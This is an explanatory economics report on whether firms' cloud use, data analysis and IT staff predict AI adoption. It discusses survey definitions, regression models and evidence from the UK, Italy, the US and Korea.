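# Digital capital and AI adoption: do cloud services, data use and IT specialists predict which firms adopt artificial intelligence?

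## What digital capital and AI adoption mean and how surveys record them

Digital capital is the systems, data, staff skills and work routines that a firm has built up to make use of computers. Statisticians count a firm as having adopted AI if it reports using at least one artificial intelligence technology from a list. Firms with more digital capital tend to be the ones that adopt AI. For example, a furniture maker with 60 employees that rents its software and storage over the internet, analyses its sales records and machine readings, and employs two trained IT specialists would probably be more likely to use AI than a furniture maker of the same size that does none of this.

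Why a variable predicts AI adoption matters to any government that wants more firms to use AI. Cloud services, data and IT staff may make AI cheaper to start or more useful once it runs. Economists would then call them complements, meaning inputs that raise the gain from using AI. Well-kept machine records are a complement if a program that predicts breakdowns saves the furniture maker more money with them than without them. But a variable can also be a proxy, which predicts AI adoption only because it reflects something else that drives adoption. A paid email service would be a proxy if firms that had one adopted AI more often only because their owners were curious. The underlying cause usually proposed is digital maturity, a supposed trait that makes a firm more likely to adopt every digital technology. An example is a firm that was early to set up a website, then an online shop, and is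 now early to use AI. Subsidies for cloud services should spread AI if the services are complements, but will mostly just increase the use of cloud services if they are proxies.

### Digital capital as a valued stock

Economists use the term more narrowly. In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2021) use it only for things that complement a firm's recorded IT assets, such as hardware and software, but do not appear on its balance sheet. These include training staff for a new system and rebuilding a business process around it, but not brands or patents. This unrecorded part is large. Brookings, the research institute that published the paper, cites an earlier estimate that hardware makes up only about 10% of total digital investment.

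Digital capital has no visible price because nobody trades it second-hand, so Tambe and colleagues inferred its value from the stock market. They used career histories on LinkedIn to count the IT workers at US listed firms from 1987 to 2016, then related each firm's market value to its assets and its spending on IT labour. Each dollar spent on IT labour was associated with about 14 dollars of market value. Shareholders do not own the workers, so Tambe and colleagues attribute most of that value to the unrecorded assets that accompany them.

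A high value of digital capital can mean a large stock or only a high price, as in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. A method from the economist Robert Hall separates price from quantity, assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Value is price times quantity, V = q × K. Adding to the stock quickly is costly, so firms do it only when an installed unit is worth more than its purchase price. This gives q = 1 + α × g, where g is the growth of the stock since last year and α measures how steeply installation costs rise. Given α, last year's stock and this year's value determine the current price and stock. Suppose last year's stock was 100, α is 2 and the value is now 132. The stock must have grown by 10% to 110, at a price of 1.2, because 1.2 × 110 = 132.

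By this measure, the 277 firms that appear throughout the data held digital capital worth about a quarter of their physical capital by 2016. The gap between the top tenth of firms by market value and the rest widened, and the lower half accumulated almost no digital capital. More digital capital was also associated with higher productivity about two to three years later.

The estimate includes the effects of anything correlated with IT staff, which could include good management. When Tambe and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate fell from 14 dollars to about nine. Roughly a third of the association therefore came from lasting differences between firms that invest in IT and firms that do not. Every simple comparison of AI users with non-users could be distorted in the same way.

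Most studies of AI adoption cover small and unlisted firms, which have no share price to work from, so the studies rely on yes/no survey answers. Hainsworth (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?*, used five such answers from an official British survey as a proxy for digital capital: whether a firm employs IT specialists, trains them, uses cloud computing, analyses big data and personalises its website. These answers don't record amounts. The average firm in the American sample had slightly more than 3,000 IT employees in 2005, but it would give the same answer about employing IT specialists as a ten-person workshop with one technician.

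The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a firm replaces its own servers with cloud services and lays off its server administrators, it would now answer "yes" to a survey question about cloud use. But it would employ fewer IT workers, so Tambe and colleagues would attribute less digital capital to it.

### What the survey forms ask

Each year, national statistical offices in the European Union put a common set of questions to firms with at least ten people employed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) sets the variables for 2026. The Irish form, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), gives the questions in English.

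Cloud services are computing power, storage or software that a firm rents over the internet instead of owning, so free services do not count. A shop that pays a monthly fee for email and file storage counts as a cloud user, and so does a laboratory that rents processors to run its own programs.

Big data analysis means analysing large or varied data sets, as when a haulier uses its lorries' position signals to plan routes. The 2026 form has the broader heading "data analytics", which covers sensor readings, social media and satellite images, but also ordinary sales and payment records. A firm can therefore answer "yes" without analysing big data.

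An IT specialist is an employee whose main job is to develop, run or maintain IT systems, such as a network administrator. An accountant who is good with spreadsheets doesn't count, because IT is not their main job. Contractors don't count either, so a firm that relies entirely on outsourced IT, however good, answers "no" when asked whether it employs IT specialists. Firms also answer separate questions about IT training for specialists and for other employees.

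For AI, the form lists eight technologies, and the firm ticks those it uses:

- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or programming code
- generation of pictures, video or sound
- image recognition
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones

A firm that ticks one box counts as an AI user. The survey also records where the AI came from, with answers ranging from software developed by the firm's own employees to closed-source products used free of charge, such as ChatGPT. An estate agent whose staff draft advertisements with a free chatbot therefore counts the same as a carmaker that has trained its own system to spot defects. The source of the AI also differs by industry. In the 2021 survey, 53% of AI-using firms had bought ready-to-use commercial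 software, but in the information and communication sector 55% had developed their own, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). The estate agent probably needs data and specialists less than the carmaker does, but a result based on a single yes/no variable averages over both kinds of firm.

The definitions of cloud use and AI adoption also overlap. The 2026 form lists generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code, among the paid cloud services, so a firm whose only online subscription is a chatbot counts as both a cloud user and an AI user. Researchers can correct for this because the form records each cloud service separately, but simply comparing all cloud users with other firms leaves the overlap in. The British data have a similar overlap between data use and AI adoption. Hainsworth counted a firm as an AI adopter if it said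 yes to any of four questions, one of which concerned "other methods of big data analysis", so some of the link between data use and AI adoption results from the definition.

### Why adoption rates differ

The clearest evidence that wording affects measured AI adoption comes from the United States. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose because firms could now report using AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question had missed. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales.

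The St. Louis Fed had used the European pattern to project an American rate of about 34%, twice what the new question found. Part of the remaining gap may come from the form of the question. A list of eight named technologies probably helps respondents remember what they use better than one general question with a few examples.

The wording of the question also affects which firms report using AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new question raised the reported rate by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services. This is a bigger problem for this report than a change in the overall rate, because if new wording captures a different kind of adopter, a link between IT staff and AI found with the old wording may not hold.

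The reported adoption rate can also depend on who answers the survey and how their answers are weighted. Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms reported AI use to the Census Bureau, and about 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. A survey of senior executives gave 78%, but it weighted firms by number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers, so much of the gap probably comes from counting jobs instead of firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) show the same effect within a single survey, in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% after weighting by employment. Respondents' knowledge and candour may also matter. About 10–11% of the Census Bureau's respondents did not know whether their firm used AI, and Allen suspects that executives now feel some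 pressure to say that theirs does.

The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten people and the American one includes them, but the St. Louis Fed found that dropping them from the American data barely changes the adoption rate. Very small firms use AI more than their size would suggest. A higher size cutoff would matter more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees, when the overall rate was between 17% and 20%. A survey that started at 100 employees would report a very different rate.

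Several of these differences can affect a single figure. In October 2026, EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reported a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. The 42% is about double the official EU rate for the previous year. But the poll covered both AI and algorithmic management, which means digital systems that help managers schedule, monitor or assess staff and need not contain any AI.

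### Current levels

In 2025, the latest year with EU-wide figures, 20% of firms used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The share was 7.7% in 2021 and 13.5% in 2024 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025). Paid cloud services were much more common, with 52.7% of firms using them in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*).

Some national statistical offices have already published results for 2026, and they show a steep rise in AI use. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that AI use rose by 17 percentage points in one year. It also reports that 85% of firms used cloud services and 51% used data analytics; 43% had their own staff do the analysis, and 23% had an outside organisation do it. Latvia's Central Statistical Bureau's *Uzņēmumos pieaug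 mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that 18.5% of firms used AI and 50.1% used paid cloud services. The table adds Italy, whose AI rate comes from Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

| Firms with at least ten people employed | Use AI (%) | Use cloud services (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 20.0 | 52.7 |
| Italy, 2025 | 16.4 | 75.6 |
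| Finland, 2025 | 37.8 | 79.2 |
| Finland, 2026 | 55 | 85 |
| Latvia, 2025 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 18.5 | 50.1 |

Comparing countries in such a table does not isolate the effect of the cloud, because countries also differ in their industries, firm sizes and much else. Finnish firms used both cloud services and AI more than Latvian firms did. But Italian firms used cloud services almost as widely as Finnish firms in 2025 and used AI less than half as often.

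Even a perfect match between cloud and AI rates across countries would not show that the same firms use both. The Latvian totals are consistent with every AI user paying for cloud services, or with none doing so. The Finnish totals narrow the possibilities only a little. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of firms must use both, but the AI rate could still be anywhere from 47% to 65% among cloud users and from zero to 100% among other firms.

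Settling this requires linking each firm's answers. Eurostat publishes some counts of firms by combination of technologies, and DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) reproduces them. In euro-area manufacturing and utilities, 13.4% of firms analysed data in 2025 but neither used AI nor bought more than basic cloud services, so analysing data evidently does not by itself lead firms to adopt the other technologies.

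Firm size can mislead in the same way as nationality. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms use AI and 87.3% pay for cloud services, compared with 15.3% and 46.0% of small firms. In a sample that combines these firms, cloud users will use AI more often even if the cloud makes no difference among firms of equal size. This is why the two furniture makers in the example have 60 employees each.

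## How an adoption regression works: a UK survey step by step

Comparing firms of the same size, as with the two furniture makers, keeps size from distorting the result. But firms also differ in turnover, industry and much else, and even a large survey contains few pairs that match on everything. An adoption regression instead estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use when the others stay the same.

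Hainsworth's British study is useful for learning the method because its models are small and their weak points are easy to find. Its numbers are out of date, since they describe 2019, when 11% of the firms counted as AI users and "chatbot" meant a customer-service tool. In *Firm Data on AI*, a later survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, around 70% of firms used AI.

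The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran the 2019 survey, and Hainsworth matched the answers to the official business register. The matched sample has 6,468 firms, 684 of which used AI. It excludes finance, education, health care, farming and the arts. The AI users had an average of 1,765 employees, compared with 318 for the other firms.

### The linear probability model

Let y be 1 if a firm uses AI and 0 if it does not. The linear probability model writes the chance that y is 1 as a sum:

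P(y = 1) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a characteristic of the firm, such as its number of employees or a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0. The constant a is the predicted probability for a firm whose x values are all zero. Each b is a coefficient, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines as the change in the probability when that x changes and the others stay fixed. If cloud use has a coefficient of 0.03, cloud users are three percentage points more likely to use AI than non-users that match them on the other variables.

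The usual way to find the coefficients is least squares. For each firm, a computer squares the gap between the actual y and the predicted probability. It picks the coefficients that make the sum of these squares as small as possible.

An invented example shows why a regression should hold other variables fixed. Suppose that 80 of 100 large firms use the cloud and 20 use AI, while 20 of 100 small firms use the cloud and 5 use AI. Suppose also that within each size group, cloud users and other firms are equally likely to use AI. Across all 200 firms, 17% of cloud users still use AI, against 8% of the rest, because most cloud users are large. A regression of AI use on cloud use alone would give a coefficient of nine percentage points, which would fall to zero if the regression also included size.

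A different sample of firms would have given slightly different coefficients, and the standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a rough 95% confidence interval, and economists call a coefficient statistically significant if that interval excludes zero. With a yes/no outcome, the spread of the gaps between outcomes and predictions depends on the predicted probability. Nearly all firms with a prediction of 2% are non-users, so their gaps are mostly small, while the gaps for firms with a prediction of 30% vary much more. Hainsworth used robust standard errors, which allow for this difference.

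Standard errors do not account for firms that never answered. According to ONS's *E-commerce and ICT activity, UK* (2021), the pandemic made firms harder to reach, and only 62% of sampled firms were included in the 2019 results, down from 76% a year earlier. ONS advised caution about firms with fewer than ten employees, which Hainsworth's sample includes.

R-squared measures how much better the model fits than a single guess for every firm:

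R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps from the model's predictions) ÷ (sum of squared gaps from the overall adoption rate)

It is 0 if the model does no better than predicting 10.6%, the adoption rate in the sample, for every firm, and 1 if it gets every firm exactly right.

### What size, industry and digital capital explain

Hainsworth's first model uses turnover, employment and industry, and explains 4.4% of the variation in AI use. An extra thousand employees is associated with a 0.7 percentage point increase in the likelihood of using AI. The model compares each industry with administrative services. Construction firms are 8.5 points less likely to use AI than firms in that group, and manufacturers are 5.4 points less likely. IT firms do not differ significantly from administrative ones, perhaps because a firm with only a customer-service chatbot counted as using AI.

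A larger model keeps turnover and employment, drops industry and adds the five yes/no answers that stand in for digital capital. It explains 15.8% of the variation.

| Yes/no variable | Coefficient (percentage points) | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses big data | 17.2 | 1.0 | 15.2 to 19.2 |
| Personalises its website | 10.8 | 1.7 | 7.4 to 14.2 |
| Trains IT specialists | 6.4 | 1.3 | 3.8 to 9.0 |
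| Uses cloud services | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| Employs IT specialists | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 to 3.1 |

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a Canadian study by Li and Liu, with data from 2019 and 2021, in which complementary capabilities predicted AI adoption, as they did in Britain.

Hainsworth describes firms that use big data as "17% more likely" to have adopted AI, but the coefficient is in percentage points. If we leave out the firm-size terms, which are small, a firm that uses only cloud services has a 2.9% predicted probability of having adopted AI. If it also analyses big data, the probability is 20.1%, about seven times as high. A 17% increase would raise the 2.9% only to 3.4%.

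The coefficients on employing and training IT specialists need to be read together. ONS harmonised its survey with the EU's. On the EU's model form for that year, the *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2020*, a firm without IT specialists must answer "no" to the question about training them. If British firms did the same, the 1.3-point coefficient on employing specialists compares firms that employ them but don't train them with firms that have none. For firms that do both, the two coefficients add up to 7.7 points. The coefficient on employing specialists is not significant, but the effect may not be zero, because the interval reaches 3.1 points, slightly more than the estimate for cloud services.

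### Logit and probit

A straight line can leave the range of possible probabilities. The constant in Hainsworth's larger model is −0.001, so a tiny firm with no digital capital has a predicted probability of −0.1%. The logit model avoids this by working with odds, meaning the probability that a firm uses AI divided by the probability that it does not. It makes the logarithm of the odds a straight-line sum:

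log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

*A New Look at the Odds Ratio in Logistic Regression* (2025) explains how to convert log-odds to odds and then to probability. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, whatever they were before. If a firm starts at a probability of 20%, its odds are 0.25. Doubling them to 0.5 gives a probability of 33%, a gain of 13 points. A firm that starts at 2% reaches only 3.9%. A logit model keeps probabilities between 0 and 100%, but this means the percentage-point change for a given coefficient depends on the firm's starting probability.

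Hainsworth checked the results with a probit, which is similar to a logit but based on the normal distribution. For a small firm with no digital capital, the probit implies a 1.8% probability of adopting AI, compared with −0.1% in the linear model. The coefficients all have the same signs as in the linear model, but employing IT specialists is now statistically significant. In the linear model, specialists add the same amount to every firm's probability of adoption. In the probit, they add about one percentage point for a firm with no other digital capital and about five for a firm that already uses cloud services and big data. The shape of the probit curve produces this difference automatically, so it is not evidence that specialists and data are complements.

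Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2023), in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, found a similar disagreement between models in data on mortgage lending. The linear model gave a smaller and only marginally significant effect of race on loan approval, while logit and probit gave larger and clearly significant ones. Their simulations also show that a linear model's coefficients can be accurate on average even when many of its predictions fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the prediction of −0.1% is no reason to reject Hainsworth's linear estimates. The finding on IT specialists, however, depends on the choice of model, so it does not show that employing them makes no difference.

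### Association and forecasting

Suppose the furniture maker uses cloud services, analyses big data, and employs and trains IT specialists, but does not personalise its website. With 60 employees, the size terms are negligible. Its predicted probability of using AI is

−0.1 + 3.0 + 17.2 + 1.3 + 6.4 = 27.8%

The probit gives the first furniture maker about a 28% probability of using AI. The probability for the other, which has none of these things, is close to zero. This is a strong association, but the first firm is still more likely not to use AI than to use it. Adding a personalised website raises its predicted probability to 39%, and only very large firms, with turnover in the billions of pounds, get past 50%.

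In a linear probability model, the R-squared equals the average prediction for users minus the average prediction for non-users. Here, an R-squared of 15.8% and an adoption rate of 10.6% imply that, across the whole sample, the average AI user had a predicted probability of about 25% and the average non-user about 9%. The two groups' predictions must still overlap a lot.

Chen and colleagues point out that economists mostly use such models to measure the effect of one variable with the others held fixed, and seldom to predict. A low R-squared doesn't undermine that use, because a coefficient can be precise and important even when most of the variation comes from things no survey recorded. A low R-squared is a problem when someone wants to pick out individual firms, for example to decide which ones should get advice on AI.

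To find out whether a model can do that, a researcher would set aside perhaps a fifth of the firms, estimate the coefficients on the rest, and then predict which of the firms set aside use AI. The share of correct predictions would be a poor measure, because calling every firm a non-user would be right 89% of the time in Hainsworth's sample without identifying a single AI user. It is more useful to measure the share of AI users the model identifies and the number of non-users it wrongly labels as users. Hainsworth reports no test of this kind. With 6,468 firms and only seven variables, the model has little room to fit chance patterns, so it would probably do about as well on the held-out firms as on the others. The test would add a count of the errors at each cutoff. A harder test would be to forecast which of the firms that did not use AI in 2019 would start later.

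Bloise, Fiorelli and Meliciani (2025), in *Predicting AI patenting of European firms*, studied a related question, which firms apply for AI patents. Their 3,243 firms had all filed a European patent application in 2020, and 3.7% had filed one for AI. They used the firms' characteristics from 2016 to 2019 as predictors and held out 20% of the firms to test the models. Among the held-out firms, a probit identified only 8% of the AI patenters, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified 82%.

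The reported scores imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 11% of the firms that were not AI patenters. Out of 1,000 similar firms, 37 would be AI patenters. The model would find 30 of them but also flag about 103 other firms, so roughly three in four flagged firms would be mistakes. The held-out group contained only about two dozen AI patenters, so a single firm moves the share found by about four points. Inventing AI is also much rarer than using it, so these rates are little guide to how well anyone could forecast ordinary adoption.

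The survey's age also limits its use for forecasting. If most British firms now use AI, predicting a 28% chance of adoption for a firm with this much digital capital is far too low, even if the gaps between firms have stayed the same.

### When the outcome contains the predictor

Big data analysis has the largest coefficient in Hainsworth's model, but it is also the one to trust least. A firm scored "yes" on this variable if it analysed big data from any source. It could count as an AI user through any of four questions, one about chatbots and three about analysing big data with machine learning, language processing or "other methods". On the EU's model form, only firms that report analysing big data from at least one source are asked about methods. If ONS used the same routing, a firm that did not analyse big data could count as an AI user only through the chatbot question, and part of the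 17.2 points would come from the layout of the form.

Many of the firms counted as AI users may not have used AI. Hainsworth reports that 35% of AI users used chatbots, 12% other methods, 10% machine learning and 6% language processing. Even if no firm used two of these, that adds up to only 63%, so at least 37% were counted for some other reason. They probably qualified through a separate question about whether another business had analysed big data for the firm, since Hainsworth also reports that 66% of AI users had an outside business do the work. A shop that paid a consultancy to study its customers' locations would then count as an AI user even if the consultancy used no AI. At most 51% of the AI users, or about 5% of the whole sample, reported using a chatbot, machine learning or language processing.

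Firms' answers were also inconsistent. Analysing big data requires some method, so every firm that reported doing it should have ticked at least "other methods" and counted as an AI user. The model's predictions imply that most did not.

Hainsworth could have checked how much this matters by using chatbot adoption alone as the outcome, because the chatbot question does not depend on the big data questions. Chatbot adoption might overlap a little with website personalisation, since both suit firms with many online customers, but neither answer determines the other.

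Eurostat defined AI use more narrowly, with almost the same questions. *Artificial intelligence in EU enterprises* gives its rate for 2020 as 7% of firms with at least ten people, counting machine learning, language technology, chatbots and service robots but not other methods. Its later list of AI technologies, as given in *AI technologies* (2025) from the Dutch statistical office CBS, drops the general item. Studies that use this list still have to account for machine learning's need for data, but a firm no longer counts as an AI user just because it analyses a lot of data.

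### Missing industry and a single year

Because the larger model leaves out industry, the coefficients on its digital variables can partly reflect differences between industries. Construction firms seldom used AI in 2019. If they also seldom analysed big data, the big data coefficient includes some of the gap in AI use between construction and other industries. Even with industry included, the digital variables would add at least 11.4 percentage points to the R-squared, because size and industry alone reach 4.4% and adding industry to the larger model could not lower its R-squared below 15.8%. Most of those points could still come from the overlap in definitions, because the big data variable alone explains about 10% of the variation. Adding industry could also shift the individual coefficients in either direction. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of which listed companies buy ChatGPT's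 business version, includes industry in its linear probability model and uses revenue and employment from the year before.

The questions that Hainsworth needed for AI appear only in the 2019 data. The survey's questions changed each year with Eurostat's requirements, according to ONS's *E-commerce and Digital Economy Survey* (2024). With one year of AI data, the model cannot show whether a firm moved to the cloud and then tried machine learning, tried machine learning and then needed the cloud to run it, or had an ambitious new manager who bought both. The order is even less certain because ONS asked about machine learning "during 2019" but about cloud services in the present tense, and began collecting answers in January 2020. Some firms may have bought the cloud services that "predict" their AI use after they had started using AI.

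## How cloud services and data could lead a firm to AI

Even if a survey recorded the date of every purchase, and cloud services always came before AI, this would not show that one led to the other. Cloud services and data would lead a firm to AI only if they complemented it, and how much they help depends on whether the firm builds its AI or buys it ready-made. Suppose the furniture maker wants to predict when its cutting machines will break down. It could train a model on its own records or subscribe to a warning service from the machines' manufacturer.

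### What renting computers changes

Renting turns a large purchase into a running cost. Suppose a server that can train the model costs €40,000, and a similar one costs €2 an hour to rent. The furniture maker would have to rent for 20,000 hours, more than two years without a break, before spending as much as the server costs. A firm that runs models day and night may eventually be better off with its own machine. In a speech on Italian banks, Italy's central bank, Banca d'Italia (2024), called the cloud an efficient and flexible way to obtain IT at relatively low cost. It added that a bank using the cloud hands over almost all of a function that nearly every part of its business depends on.

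Lower starting costs make more trials worthwhile. Suppose an AI model has a one in five chance of working and would save the firm €100,000 if it did. If the firm has to buy a €40,000 server first, it can expect to lose €20,000 (0.2 × 100,000 − 40,000 = −20,000). If it can rent a server for a €1,000 trial and buy one only if the trial succeeds, it can expect to gain €11,000 (0.2 × (100,000 − 40,000) − 1,000 = 11,000). With an even chance of success, the project would be worth starting either way. Renting therefore matters most when a firm is unsure that AI will work. It doesn't reduce the cost of staff time, which can easily exceed the cost of the hardware.

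Cloud services can also bring a firm's data together. The furniture maker's machine readings may sit on a computer in the workshop, its repair bills in an accounting program and its orders in a sales system. If all three move to the same online storage, a model can use them together. Otherwise somebody has to export and match the files by hand, which is manageable for a trial but not for daily warnings. Using cloud services doesn't guarantee this, because a firm that rents its accounting software from one supplier and its sales system from another still has separate records.

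Finally, the cloud storage provider usually offers AI tools on the same platform. *Embracing the digital transition*, a Banca d'Italia study (Bencivelli, Formai and colleagues, 2025), points out that these platforms come with preconfigured templates and settings, which make advanced AI accessible to more users. Without them, the furniture maker would need someone to install and configure the software.

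A firm can run AI on its own computers if it has the equipment and the staff, so Bencivelli and colleagues go too far in treating the cloud as a requirement for AI. Almost 75% of the respondents in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence in Italian financial markets* used outside cloud services for AI, which leaves about a quarter that did not report doing so.

If the furniture maker subscribes to the warning service instead, it can skip most of these steps. The machine manufacturer pays for the computers, runs the trials and combines the data, and the furniture maker only needs a connection to send its readings.

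### Early cloud users in Italy

Bencivelli and colleagues used the central bank's survey of Italian firms with at least 20 employees, which covers industry and private services but not construction or finance. The 3,356 firms that answered in early 2024 were 81% of those surveyed. Cloud use had risen from 28% of firms in 2020 to 52%, and AI use from 4% to 13%. Even if every AI user also used the cloud, only a quarter of cloud users would have had AI.

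Most cloud users without AI probably had more than basic services such as email. According to official figures reported in 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025*, 68.1% of firms bought intermediate or advanced cloud services. Only 16.4% used AI that year, so at least half of all firms had more than basic cloud services and no AI. Among the smallest firms, 44% use the cloud at least to a limited extent and 5% use AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Micro-enterprises*. The cloud may make AI easier to adopt, but most firms that have it have not adopted AI so far.

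In the central bank's study, firms that used the cloud in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2024 than firms of similar size, age and region that did not. They were also more likely to be early users of generative AI. Bencivelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the cloud enables later digital investments. The four-year gap supports this interpretation, because few firms can have bought cloud services in 2020 for the AI they used in 2024.

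Their results also suggest another explanation, that good managers may have chosen the cloud early and AI later without the first choice affecting the second. Firms with more structured management in 2020 were more likely to use both the cloud and AI that year, and more likely to use AI in 2024. The comparison of early cloud users with other firms adjusts for size, region, age, exports and membership of a business group, but not for management or industry. AI use differed by industry in 2024, from 3% of textile and clothing firms to 29% in a group that includes professional services. The comparison also measures AI use in 2024 instead of first use since 2020, so it can include firms that already had both technologies at the start.

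Regional differences are another reason for doubt. Firms in southern Italy were less likely to use the cloud than similar firms elsewhere, but location made no clear difference to AI use. If the cloud strongly encouraged AI, southern firms should have lagged in both. With so few AI users, however, the survey could have missed a modest gap.

The study provides less evidence about cheap trials of AI. About 40% of the firms with AI were using it experimentally and only 13% extensively. But when Bencivelli and colleagues compared early cloud users with other firms, they counted a firm as an AI user in 2024 only if its use was limited or extensive. Their comparison therefore leaves out experimental use, where renting computers should help most.

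### What a prediction model needs from data

Suppose the furniture maker's mechanics write every repair in a paper logbook. A model cannot learn from the logbook until somebody types in the entries or scans them into text a computer can read.

Digital records still have to match. If a machine is "the old saw" in the logbook and "unit 7" in the sensor file, the model cannot link its breakdowns to the readings that came before them. Wrong dates may do more harm than missing ones. If a mechanic enters a repair a week late, the model will be trained on readings from a broken machine as if they were normal.

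Regular analysis is useful even before a firm has any AI. A manager who reviews breakdowns every month will notice many of these errors. The manager will also know how well the present routine, such as servicing each machine every three months, prevents breakdowns. Without that knowledge, the firm could not tell whether an AI model was an improvement.

The model also needs enough examples of the event it is meant to predict. Twelve machines that each record one reading a minute produce more than six million readings a year, but if they broke down only nine times, the model has only nine breakdowns to learn from. More examples help, but each one adds less than the last. For example, the typical error in an estimated average is proportional to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of examples, so it takes four times as many examples to halve the error. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The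 Power of Prediction*, cite research that found similar diminishing returns when firms use more data to make forecasts.

With the ready-made warning service, the furniture maker does not need to collect a history of breakdowns, because the manufacturer has learned from its other customers' breakdowns. The furniture maker must still supply current digital readings, and it needs some record of breakdowns to judge whether the warnings are right. A chatbot that drafts advertisements needs none of this, so good data should matter most for firms that build their own prediction models.

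### Data and forecasting in American factories

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants about 2015, with some questions about 2010. Plants were legally required to answer, and 70.9% did. They were asked how often they relied on predictive analytics, defined as statistical models that forecast things like demand, production or staffing. Among plants with data for both years, the share using predictive analytics rose from 73% in 2010 to 80% in 2015. Few can have been using AI, since machine learning was still rare in American firms in 2018. The study therefore covers the step before AI, when a firm makes regular forecasts from its data.

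The best evidence that data encourages forecasting comes from plants that had to collect it. About a quarter of the plants surveyed said that government rules or agencies at least partly decided what data they collected. Paper mills and chemical plants, for example, must monitor their emissions, and many employers must record injuries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each plant's use of predictive analytics from 0 for never to 4 for daily, and the average was 1.12. Plants that were required to collect data scored 0.32 higher than others in the same narrow industry, after adjusting for size, IT equipment, education and management.

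Regulators require this data to protect health and safety, so a manager's enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation than if the plant had chosen to collect it. But a reporting requirement can bring trained staff and new computer systems as well as data, and any of these could encourage forecasting. Managers who work with data every day may also be more aware of the rules when they fill in the form.

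A plant's layout also affects how much data it produces. In continuous-flow production, goods move steadily through a fixed sequence of machines, and the machines' sensors record large amounts of comparable data. In a job shop, which makes small batches to order, each job may take a different route. Fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to continuous flow, so hardly any can have chosen their layout to suit predictive analytics.

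Brynjolfsson and colleagues put continuous-flow plants in one category with plants that use cellular production, which arranges machines in small groups. Plants in this category were 1.1 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive analytics. The difference in productivity was clearer, as users of predictive analytics were 3.1% more productive than non-users in these plants, but only 0.1% more productive in the rest. This is what one would expect if forecasts need plentiful, regular data. But stoppages also cost more in a plant full of expensive machinery, so an equally accurate forecast would be worth more there.

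The study also measured IT capital, the computers and data-processing equipment that a plant had bought. Cloud services replace this spending. Only plants in the top fifth for IT capital were significantly more likely to use predictive analytics than those in the bottom fifth, and in a model with more controls the difference was only 1.5 points. About three quarters of all plants already used predictive analytics, so a lack of hardware can't have been much of an obstacle. It may be a bigger obstacle to machine learning, which often needs more computing power.

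Predictive analytics was associated with 4.1% higher productivity in plants in the top tenth for IT capital and 0.8% higher productivity in other plants. The 3.3-point difference has a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 7.0 points, which includes zero, so it is weaker evidence than the result for plant layout.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that plants with high IT capital, an educated workforce and flow production are over 26% more likely to use predictive analytics than plants with none of these. They get this figure by dividing a difference of 5.4 percentage points by 20.6%, the constant in their model. Relative to the 74% of plants that used predictive analytics, 5.4 points is an increase of about 7%.

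### Korean firms that adopted everything at once

In *What determines AI adoption?*, Cho, DeStefano and colleagues tracked the same South Korean firms across 2017 and 2018, using an official survey that asked about AI, cloud services and big data. The share of firms using AI rose from 1.4% to 2.7% over that period. They excluded firms that used AI in both years and examined which of the remaining 11,063 started using it in 2018.

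One model uses the technologies a firm already had in 2017, and another uses those it adopted between 2017 and 2018. Both adjust for sales, age, industry, region, foreign ownership, productivity and intangible assets such as software. The table gives the estimated percentage-point difference in the probability of starting to use AI, with standard errors in brackets. The Internet of Things means sensors and other devices that exchange data over the internet.

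| Technology | Already in use in 2017, linear model | Adopted 2017–2018, linear model | Adopted 2017–2018, probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data analysis | 2.1 (2.2) | 23.2 (2.9) | 8.7 (1.9) |
| Cloud services | 0.1 (1.9) | 5.8 (2.2) | 1.4 (0.7) |
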